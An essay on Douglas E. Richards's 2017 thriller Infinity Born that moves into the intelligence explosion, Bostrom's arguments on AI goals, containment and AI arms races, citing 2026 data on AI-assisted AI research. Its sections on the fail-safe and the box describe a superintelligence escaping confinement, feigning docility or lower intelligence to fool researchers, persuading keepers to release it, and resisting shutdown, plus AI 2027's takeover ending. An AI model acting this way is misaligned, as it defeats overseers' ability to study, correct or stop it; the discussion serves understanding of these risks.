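# Douglas E. Richards's Infinity Born and the race to superintelligence

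## The author, the book and its story

*Infinity Born* is a science-fiction thriller by the American novelist Douglas E. Richards, published at the end of April 2017. In the story, the American military is about to test a machine meant to outthink every human being when somebody blows up the project, and an operative named Cameron Carr has to find out who did it. The book is a techno-thriller, meaning that its plot depends on technology described in detail. The main technology is artificial intelligence, but the book also includes orbital weapons, colonies on the Moon and Mars, and the revival of the dead.

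### From biotechnology to *Wired*

Douglas E. Richards trained as a biologist. According to his website, he studied microbiology as an undergraduate at the Ohio State University and took a master's in genetic engineering at the University of Wisconsin. He also has an MBA from the University of Chicago. At Wisconsin he engineered mutant viruses that now carry his name. He later became director of biotechnology licensing at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. People in that job negotiate deals that give one company the rights to another's discoveries, so his work involved learning about early-stage technologies and what they might become.

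Richards's first attempt at a writing career failed, as he explained around 2013 in SFFWorld's *Interview with Douglas E. Richards*. He had left biotechnology to write, but his children's books, though well reviewed, never sold enough to live on. In 2009, as a last attempt, he wrote *Wired*, a thriller for adults. Simon & Schuster and other publishers showed strong interest but turned it down, and he went back to biotechnology. Two years later he noticed the rise of e-books and put the manuscript online himself, hoping for ten or twenty readers. For several months *Wired* sold well over two thousand copies a day, and it spent five weeks on the bestseller lists of both the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. He promoted it only by giving away copies, more than a hundred thousand by the time of the interview. He then quit his job for good, and according to his website, he has now sold over three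 million copies of his books.

*Wired* was already about superintelligence. While researching an article on the brain for *National Geographic Kids*, Richards was struck that the brain beats the best supercomputers at tasks such as recognising a face, and that some autistic savants can memorise a phone book or calculate a square root instantly. He wondered what would happen if somebody could tune a brain to that level in every kind of thinking. According to BookGoodies' description of the novel, the genetic engineer Kira Miller finds a way to do this for short periods, but it may also cause ruthless megalomania. David Desh, who has left the special forces, takes one last mission to find her because she appears to be behind a bioterror plot that threatens millions, and he discovers that the plot is a small part of something larger.

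Like Richards's *Wired*, *Infinity Born* follows a soldier tracking a genius accused of mass murder, in a case that is not what it seems. But here the superintelligence is a machine instead of an enhanced human. The change matters because Kira Miller's enhancement in *Wired* wears off and she started out as a person, with a person's attachments, while a machine need not have either limit.

Richards told SFFWorld that he starts from a broad premise and repairs the logic as he goes. He said plotting can be "torture" and often leaves him stuck for weeks. He also said he had mostly read non-fiction since 2011, to learn as much science, ethics and philosophy as he could. Both habits show in *Infinity Born*, which combines several large inventions in one plot and ends with author's notes that explain which ideas are real and list his sources.

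### Editions and vocabulary

Goodreads dates the Kindle edition of *Infinity Born* to 30 April 2017, while BingeBooks dates it a day earlier and names Paragon Press as the publisher. Both give 408 pages. The StoryGraph lists a paperback published on 1 May by CreateSpace, Amazon's former self-publishing service for printed books. Paragon Press also published Richards's *Wired*, according to the wiki article *Douglas E. Richards*, so he seems to have returned to self-publishing after a spell with Tor, a large science-fiction publisher that brought out his novel *The Cure*. Corey Gagne reads the audiobook, which Blackstone Library lists at just under fourteen hours. The novel is not part of a series.

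*Infinity Born* has stayed on sale for years. The German translation is titled *Superintelligenz*, and a Walmart sales description written at least five years after the book opens with "ChatGPT is just the beginning".

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. *Artificial superintelligence*, or ASI, is a machine far better than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. An *intelligence explosion* is one supposed route from AGI to ASI, a runaway process in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so soon passes human ability. One reader on the review site Hardcover explains that in the novel AGI will probably be only a brief stage on the way to ASI, after which humans are "no longer the ruling species".

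### Three beginnings

Richards opens with several seemingly unrelated stories. Ben, a Goodreads reviewer, reads Part 1 as a set of short stories that introduce the ideas, and Part 5 as where Richards reveals how they fit together. Another reviewer, Bon Tom, was still wondering three hours in whether the book was a novel or an anthology.

The book begins with a president of the United States taking refuge in a bunker, as the forum reviewer TitaniumTi recalls in *Infinity Born by Douglas E Richards*. The president is there because somebody has dropped a tungsten rod from orbit onto a Californian town and killed thousands of people, according to the student newspaper CHHS News in *‘Infinity Born’ is a unique and mind-expanding reading experience*. The rod is a kinetic weapon, which carries no explosive and does its damage by weight and speed alone. The town became a second Silicon Valley when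 technology companies moved there because the first had become too expensive. Sacha Valero's plot summary on Goodreads spells the town's name "Turloc", presumably for Turlock, a real city in California's Central Valley.

The government soon blames the strike on Isaac Jordan, the most admired man in the world. (Valero calls him "Issac Jacobs", but CHHS News and two other Goodreads reviewers call him Jordan.) He is a genius with no formal education who discovered how to travel through space without fuel. He patented the method, used it to colonise the Moon and Mars and to mine the asteroid belt, and became a trillionaire. His company was one of those that had moved to the town. All the evidence about the strike points to him, and his home security system has recorded him killing his wife and two sons and then cutting off their heads with an axe.

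One child survives, a daughter who was staying with a friend. Federal officers take her into protective custody, but she disappears, and the authorities eventually declare her dead, assuming that her father found and killed her. Jordan escapes a worldwide manhunt. Years later he turns up dead, apparently without having revealed his motive. CHHS News says he died in South America and Valero says he died in a car accident, details that may well come from the same report.

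The next story is about Trish, a young woman who has agreed to be the subject of a year-long experiment for two million dollars, paid in instalments over many years. The experimenters put her into a virtual reality that she cannot tell from the real world and confront her with one situation after another, until they have covered every side of human psychology. They wipe her short-term memory after each test, so she begins the next without knowing about the earlier ones. Valero describes the tests as mental torture. TitaniumTi remembers a young woman with a moral dilemma at this point in the book, who is probably Trish in one of the tests.

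Richards then jumps eight years past the strike on the town, to the project that gives the book its subject. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, has spent a billion dollars on thinking machines and is ready for a final, secret test, with the president attending. An explosion destroys the project before the test can begin. Accounts differ on what was in the building. CHHS News describes an AGI, while Richards, in the description on Douglas E. Richards' *Infinity Born* page, describes a programme to create ASI. The two accounts are compatible if an AGI soon turns into an ASI, as the Hardcover reader understood, since DARPA would have been switching on the first to get the second.

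### Carr's hunt and the couple

The secretary of defense gives Cameron Carr, a navy lieutenant in special operations, the investigation and unlimited authority to pursue it. Carr is a fighter and tactician, and Riley Ridgeway does the computing. She is very good at it and can also handle herself in a fight, as the blogger Daniel Cassman notes in *Infinity Born by Douglas E. Richards* (2017). Riley and David Bram are a couple, and a Goodreads reviewer who signs as 5ngela lists them both as main characters, along with Carr and Jordan.

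A secret about the woman ties this couple to the opening. One review, which appears on both Goodreads and LibraryThing's *Infinity Born* page, summarizes the plot as a boy meeting a girl "who isn't who she seems" and then finding out who she is. A second Goodreads reviewer, Kym Gamble, writes that a scientist and his daughter have been in hiding for eight years without speaking to each other, and that the Russians know who she is and try to kidnap her. Eight years is exactly the gap between the ruined town and the DARPA explosion. So the trillionaire and his daughter, both presumed dead, are alive, and she is almost certainly Riley Ridgeway under a new name, though none of these reviewers explicitly identifies her as Riley.

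It also explains why foreign agents would want her. Whoever holds the daughter has leverage over the cleverest man alive, at a time when several powers want a superintelligence of their own. From here the book is largely a chase, with the reclusive genius and his companions against what one Goodreads reviewer, Fred M., calls an "evil bounty hunter" and companions of his own. Another reviewer remembers a Russian superspy, possibly the same man, who gloats over the heroes at his moment of triumph. Carr sets out to catch a saboteur, but his job appears to change along the way, since the reviewer Fabi remembers a secret agent who protects the innocents.

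### What Jordan was doing

Reviewers are careful not to give away the answer, but some drop hints. The Hardcover reader who summarises the premise says that the world's foremost genius destroys a city and murders his family, while Fabi, on Goodreads, calls the scientist only "seemingly evil". They can both be right if Jordan did these things and had a reason. Chris Bull's complaint that Richards explained the characters' deeds away with very little argument supports that reading. Ben recalls one character so intelligent that they were almost omniscient, and says the good characters never seemed to be in danger because there was always a hidden plan. That character sounds like Jordan, who seems to be on the heroes' side.

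The security footage is the best clue. A reviewer on Rambling Readers' *Infinity Born* page saw through the first chapter at once by combining the footage with the back cover, which doesn't mention Jordan but promises a future that includes "both extinction and immortality". On Goodreads, Ben lists bio-printing, the building of living tissue layer by layer, among the book's main inventions, and Fabi was uneasy about characters who get "reincarnated" years after their deaths. Given these details and the severed heads, the likeliest explanation is that Jordan took the heads to keep the brains, and meant to give his family new bodies once he could make them. TitaniumTi also hints at this by putting "killed off" in quotation marks when reporting the early death of a favourite character. This is a reconstruction, and it requires Jordan to have killed his wife and sons in order to save them. No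 reviewer explains what could have forced him to do that.

The reason for the strike on the town is less clear. Norm Davis, on Goodreads, writes of a superintelligence that escaped its sealed and disconnected enclosure, and jokes about humans who destroy cities with forces they barely understand. A reader on LibraryThing was terrified by the passage in which an unnamed "he" decides to "put God in a box". If Jordan had built such a machine in the town and lost control of it, he would have had a motive for dropping the rod, and later for wrecking DARPA's attempt to build another. The evidence for this theory is thin, since Davis was partly joking and admits he has forgotten much of the book, including how it ends.

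### Immortality and the ending

The return of the dead seems to belong to the second half. By the midpoint, TitaniumTi had dismissed the book as an ordinary thriller in disguise, but then found much more science fiction and some surprising turns. Bon Tom places the result in the tradition of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of the body, including death. The theme fits a story about superintelligence, because a mind that could outdo every human biologist might well solve ageing and death. Richards's premise includes this hope as well as the threat of extinction.

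Whether the revived people are Jordan's original family depends on how the revival works. If they wake up in printed bodies with their own preserved brains, they have had something like a very drastic transplant. If a machine has recorded their minds and written them into new brains, the people who wake up are copies. They would remember being the wife and sons who died, but the same recording could produce a second wife, and the two could not both be the woman who died. Reviewers do not say which method Richards chose. Fabi found that Richards dealt poorly, if at all, with the awkwardness of coming back years later, and that he never directly addressed the overcrowding that would follow if nobody died.

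Trish's role in the solution is also uncertain. Her year of tests would yield a complete record of how one person reacts to anything, which could be used to teach a machine about people or to check a copied mind against its original. Trish may also be software herself, rather than the human volunteer she believes she is. The only evidence for this is the design of the experiment, which resets her to the same state before every run, as programmers do when they test software.

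Reviewers agree that Richards ties up every strand of the plot in the ending, at length and with a good deal of explanation. None of them says who set off the explosion at DARPA, whether Carr brings anyone to justice, or whether a superintelligence is running at the end and on whose terms. Bull comes closest when he remarks that the novel would have been much better if the ASI had won early on. This implies that it does not win early, but he doesn't say whether it wins later.

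## The intelligence explosion and the problem of control

Richards regularly ends his novels with author's notes, as he does in *Infinity Born*. The novelist Alessandra Torre (2022) interviewed him about his use of research in *Enhance your fiction using research and facts*. He said that the notes run to about twenty pages with references, and that some people read them before the novel. He also said that the more a science-fiction writer can link a far-out concept to reality, the better.

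Public information about the notes to *Infinity Born* comes from readers, none of whom gives the list of sources. On Goodreads, Fabi describes a synopsis of the research and a guide to it, and another reviewer calls the appendix "a book in and of itself". TitaniumTi looked up some of the references, including newspaper articles, and found "a particle of science" behind ideas that had seemed purely invented, though it was still very far from what happens in the novel.

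Elon Musk is the only person any of these readers names from the notes. Richards mentions him often, and with an admiration that irritated Sacha Valero. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so some of Bostrom's thinking could have reached Richards that way. But Richards had an obvious reason to mention Musk anyway, since his novel is about a trillionaire who colonises Mars. Although the novel has parallels with Bostrom's arguments, nobody has shown that Richards borrowed from them.

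### How an explosion would work

The argument is much older than either book. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

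Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 Good suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction", according to the documentary film-maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Nothing in Good's reasoning fixes the speed. Each new design might take an afternoon or a century. Bostrom deals with this in *Superintelligence* by means of a simple formula:

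rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. At first human engineers supply the effort. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine begins to supply most of it, and from then on every improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one.

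What happens after that depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that a machine's ability starts at 1, that its design effort always equals its ability, and that its first doubling takes a year. Its ability has to double ten times to grow about a thousandfold.

| Recalcitrance | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Halves whenever ability doubles | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years |
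| Doubles whenever ability doubles | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |

Constant recalcitrance gives steady exponential growth, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance falls, growth speeds up until ability becomes infinite at the two-year mark, which is impossible for a real machine, so the formula must stop applying before then. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, the machine keeps improving itself as Good predicted, but achieves little within a human lifetime, so self-improvement alone isn't enough for an explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low for a machine near the human level, because it could read whole libraries or run on more hardware. He therefore expected the rise to superintelligence to take between minutes and a few years.

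Richards's premise depends on low recalcitrance. AGI is only a brief stage in the novel, and a single "final test", as CHHS News describes it, is important enough to bring the president to the building. That makes sense only if the researchers think the crossover is close and that what follows will come soon after.

The writer Kevin Kelly attacked this picture in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that *Wired* published in April 2017, the month the novel came out. Kelly argued that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, which animals and machines have in different proportions, rather than a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody would rank squirrels above people in intelligence. If there is no single scale for a machine to race up, Kelly thought, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

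I think the squirrel is less of a problem for Good than Kelly supposed.

The explosion needs a machine that excels at AI research, though it could be poor at other tasks. Kelly's essay also makes a better objection, that thinking alone does not produce knowledge because somebody has to run experiments, which take time. In Bostrom's formula, this delay is a source of recalcitrance. It matters most for the immortality that Richards promises, since even a perfect drug has to go through years of clinical trials. AI research is quicker because its experiments run on computers, but the largest training runs still take months.

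### The evidence of 2026

In 2017 both halves of the formula were guesswork. AI companies have since begun publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their own research.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes results from CORE-Bench in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model must reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Choosing what to try next is harder to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* observes that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such choices. It reports that Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in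 April 2026.

The effect on speed is smaller than Claude's share of the coding would suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report credited Claude with a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, but described research as significantly faster with AI and not yet twice as fast. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go about a third faster, while at 90% it would go ten times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* identifies human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

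Those figures concern optimisation power. The most striking evidence on the rate of improvement itself comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, covers 13 OpenAI models. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

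Falling recalcitrance would produce a sudden steepening, but so could a backlog of human research. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. If it then fixed the problem, it could have applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. Loss would drop steeply for a while without any help from automated AI researchers. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim to know that it happened.

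Broader measures leave the same doubt. The Next Web reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But in an explosion the doubling time would keep shrinking, and a single drop could come from a single new method. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this is what happened: OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models. It finds no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and this unevenness gives Kelly's argument some support.

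Models can also improve without their loss falling. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the sceptical case, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They see a growing gap between AI's fast progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This is good evidence that the agents could not yet replace a research team, but weaker evidence against an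 explosion, because a good deal of AI research is easy to check. For example, an agent can measure whether a change lowers pretraining loss without needing expert reviewers to judge it.

So the first half of Good's argument has started to come true, and AI now does a substantial share of the work of improving AI. The figures do not yet show the runaway growth that Richards's plot requires, and they may not show it promptly if it starts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

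### Whose goals?

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, we can't count on an intelligence explosion being good news, because very intelligent machines won't necessarily be kind. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at physics, understand human ethics perfectly, and care only about making paperclips.

A machine could be dangerous without malice or even a mistake on its part. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises a failure that Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the machine does what people asked in a way they did not foresee and would hate. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Only a very capable machine could fail like this, and people might not get a second try.

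Richards seems to treat the question of goals in two ways. Patrick, a Goodreads reviewer, says the novel raises the question of whether a sentient computer would be friendly. That leaves either answer open, which fits Bostrom's thesis. But on the back cover, the danger depends on who controls the superintelligence, which could lift humanity "in the right hands" and is a terrible threat in the wrong ones. This assumes that the machine will do what its owner wants. If Bostrom is right, neither the Americans nor the Russians can count on that, and stealing the machine from a villain does not solve the problem.

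Several readers also describe the novel's machine as becoming sentient, meaning that it has experiences of its own. Bostrom's argument does not require sentience, because a machine can act toward a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it takes a queen.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, objected in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that Bostrom moves too easily from what is possible to what is likely. Goertzel accepted that a brilliant machine could in principle have a stupid goal. But he argued that people will build the first AGIs, teach them and work alongside them, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds, and he expected the AGIs' values to develop together with their intelligence.

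That is a fair complaint about probabilities, but Bostrom's thesis was only meant to rule out the assumption that intelligence brings good values with it, and AI companies don't act on that assumption. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that Anthropic's models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The company therefore has to teach those qualities. Goertzel could reply that because it does teach them, the paperclip machine is a poor guide to what people will build. The disagreement then depends on how well the teaching works, which a thought experiment can't settle.

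### The fail-safe and the box

If nobody can be sure of a machine's goals, the obvious precaution is a way to turn it off. Patrick mentions that the novel considers what people would need as a fail-safe if the computer proved unfriendly.

Bostrom's second claim about goals, instrumental convergence, explains why this is difficult. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A machine designed to cure cancer and a machine designed to make paperclips will both do better if they keep running, keep their present goals, become more intelligent and gain more resources. Each can work out, without fearing death, that it will achieve less once somebody has switched it off. A fail-safe therefore has to work against a machine that has a reason to disable it and may be better at planning than the people who designed it.

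Goertzel doubted this picture too, because it treats a mind as a device for maximising one fixed goal. Human minds reorganise themselves and outgrow their old aims, and he expected advanced machines to do the same. But a machine whose goals change still needs to keep running to pursue the new ones. Reinforcement learning also pushes today's models some way towards Bostrom's picture, since it rewards them for completing tasks.

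The other precaution is confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing, and the novel's version is elaborate. The sealed enclosure that Norm Davis recalls is a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. The passage about putting God in a box, which the LibraryThing reader found frightening, presumably concerns the same idea. Bostrom discusses a very similar setup, with a metal mesh around the computer in case it finds a way to transmit radio signals with its own circuits.

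The mesh would not stop a superintelligent machine from manipulating the people outside. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of *Superintelligence* explains that researchers would want to study the machine until they knew it was safe, but that it would probably realise it was confined and work out what behaviour they hoped to see. It could act docile, or less intelligent than it was, until they relaxed. It could also talk them into giving it more hardware. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried a version of this in 2002, playing a boxed machine in text conversations with two volunteers who had promised to keep it in. Both let it out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how he persuaded them, but a superintelligent machine could be more persuasive than he was.

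The novel's machine also escapes, though Davis does not say whether it breaks its containment or gets out through the people guarding it. Bostrom still regarded confinement as a useful extra precaution for a limited period, while researchers study a machine and learn how to use it safely. Confinement cannot be a permanent answer, because a machine that affects nothing outside its box is useless. Even answers on a screen affect the outside world if people act on them, and DARPA spent a billion dollars on a superintelligence in order to use its advice.

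## The race to build it first

If a superintelligent machine is hard to control, that is a reason to build it slowly, but nobody in *Infinity Born* does. According to the book's Goodreads description, power players around the world "will stop at nothing to get there first".

They are in a hurry because they believe the first ASI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. (According to later sales copy on AbeBooks, the country that wins will dominate the globe.) They also believe that the people who build the machine will control it. Someone who holds both beliefs will want to win, but someone who expects the machine to dominate the world and doubts that anyone can control it should want nobody to finish.

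The governments in the novel seem to assume that an ASI would obey them. Neither the Americans, who pay for the DARPA project, nor the Russians, who pursue Jordan's daughter, would have much use for one that ignored their orders.

The saboteur's motive is harder to determine. A rival power might blow up the American project to gain time for its own, but someone who thought no government could control a superintelligence might also want to destroy it. Jordan would fit the second description if he had lost control of a machine of his own, but that is only a guess.

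### What a head start is worth

Whether the first machine would give its builder dominance depends mostly on how fast it improves. If the rise to superintelligence takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader or steal from it, but if it takes days, the leader may finish before anybody else has started.

The growth rates in the previous section's table show how much this matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one a month behind the other, and the leader's ability has grown about a thousandfold. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 6% more able than its rival. If recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles, the leader is about 44 times as able, because most of its growth came in the last month.

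To defeat a rival, even a far cleverer machine in a data centre would need factories and weapons, or people willing to act for it. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described how it might get them. He suggested that superintelligent machines would at first coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone, and the machines' owners would convert car factories to make robots. The robots would then build more factories. Kokotajlo thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double in size every few weeks, since grass already grows that fast.

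Grass shows that physics allows such growth, but that is far from proof that engineers could match it with mines and steelworks. Kokotajlo himself expects producing robots to be more of a bottleneck than teaching them to work.

The leader might not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Kokotajlo takes only limited comfort from the nuclear comparison, because strong norms now discourage the use of nuclear weapons and no such norm covers superintelligence. He expects governments eventually to see a rival's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. Whoever is behind would then have a reason to strike before the leader finishes, and the novel's explosion at DARPA may be such a strike.

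### How a race makes a disaster more likely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race dynamic, in which competitors who fear an uncontrolled machine still cut back on safety because each also fears that another will finish first.

Each team in the model has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

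A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the follower.

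That point is easy to find. To overtake, the follower must set its safety just below the leader's safety minus 0.2, and this is also roughly what it can expect to gain by winning. If it stays behind, it can expect the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The two are equal when

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. At that level neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can afford complete safety.

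The leader wins in all these cases, so the danger comes entirely from the threat of being overtaken. Both teams would be better off if they kept to an agreement to be completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader kept the agreement, the follower could expect nearly 0.8 by cheating.

This makes the back cover's warning about superintelligence in the wrong hands rather alarming, because anyone who believes it about a rival has enmity close to 1 and, in the model, will take much bigger risks than someone who would only be disappointed to lose. Spies and saboteurs increase the danger if they narrow the leader's lead. With enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%.

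### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when the size of the lead isn't fixed in advance. They give each team a random capability between zero and some upper limit. If the limit is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the team that cuts the most corners wins, so every team drops all its precautions. A higher limit always makes the race safer.

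With an upper limit of 2 on skill, a difference in skill can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by abandoning safety. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
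| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every row. More surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it would face the extra risk whenever it won. If it knows it is just behind, it can see exactly how much safety it would have to cut to take the lead.

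Both findings have exceptions that are missing from the paper's abstract. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an upper limit of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. And if skill matters little and enmity is low, teams may be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each knows only its own. For two teams with an upper limit of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. The risk is never higher than in either case when teams don't know even their own capability, but governments can hardly keep their own scientists from knowing how they are doing.

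To reduce enmity and the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. They also note that secrecy can make a race safer but gets in the way of trust.

The model simplifies the race by giving every team the same enmity and assuming that nobody hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. Teams also set their safety levels once and can't react as the race goes on. One commenter on LessWrong's *AI arms race* page proposed adding a government regulator. The page also contains the objection that teams may need some kinds of safety to make an AI that is effective in the real world. I think this objection is serious, because a company can't sell an assistant that ignores its instructions, and precautions that make a product work better need not make a team lose the race. The objection applies less to a machine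 that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, since its makers would have a working product until the disaster.

### Objections to racing

The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A LessWrong reviewer explains in *Book Review* that they mean the title literally, if the builders use anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees with them but would add "probably" before "dies".

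If they are right, an uncontrolled ASI would leave no human winner, whether Americans or Russians switched it on. A longer lead would not help, because the leader could not use the extra time to make the ASI safe. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that leading AI companies had set out to build machines that exceed people at all mental tasks, not to make chatbots. He wants the United States, China and other countries to stop them together.

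The reviewer's "probably" matters because even a small chance of a good outcome can be enough to make a government race. Suppose that any ASI has a 10% chance of turning out well, whoever builds it. A government with enmity of 1 gets nothing if its rival builds the machine, so it would race for the 10% chance even though it expected to die. Convincing governments of the danger is therefore not enough if each still expects the other to go ahead. They would also need a way to stop together, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do not have.

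In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the idea that there has to be a race. He argues that AI companies present superintelligence as inevitable because this brings them money and keeps regulators away. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a competitor who might be less careful. He says talk of an arms race with China gives countries the same justification and makes reckless racing look patriotic. He thinks that who holds technological power is a political choice.

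He is right that enmity is not a fact of nature, and Armstrong and colleagues would agree, since they list ways to lower it. But a belief that suits a company can still be true. O'Sullivan also treats superintelligence as a distraction from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. That argument is less persuasive now that AI does a substantial share of the work of improving AI. His case against the race doesn't depend on it, because the public has more reason to want a say in who builds superintelligence if it is close. The writer Robert Wright, who takes the risk of AI going rogue seriously, told Lawfare that racing towards superintelligence is dangerously destabilising.

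### The novel and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, is the best-known recent account of such a race. It describes a path from today's AI to superintelligence by the end of the decade, with the United States and China each afraid to slow down. Within weeks it had more than a million readers, one of whom was the American vice president, JD Vance.

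The race Richards imagined is more old-fashioned than the one in *AI 2027*. His Americans work in a secret military programme, and his Russians go after a scientist because so much depends on what that one genius knows. In *AI 2027*, private companies build the AI, and the main target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. A kidnapped scientist can work for only one side at a time, but both sides can run a model after its weights are stolen, so a single theft can wipe out a lead.

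Kokotajlo thinks such a theft is quite plausible. Security staff at AI companies have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it really wanted. The race also discourages companies from adopting the measures that might stop this, because those measures would slow them down against their competitors, according to Rodriguez's introduction to the interview.

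*AI 2027* has two endings. If the race continues, it can end in a takeover by AI whose goals nobody managed to set properly. In the other, the developers pause at the last minute to solve that problem, and they succeed. Kokotajlo calls even this a "terrifying path" and does not recommend aiming for it. Richards's back cover takes for granted that the builders of the first machine will control it. *AI 2027* accepts that the machine could bring dominance, but treats its builders' control over it as very much in doubt.

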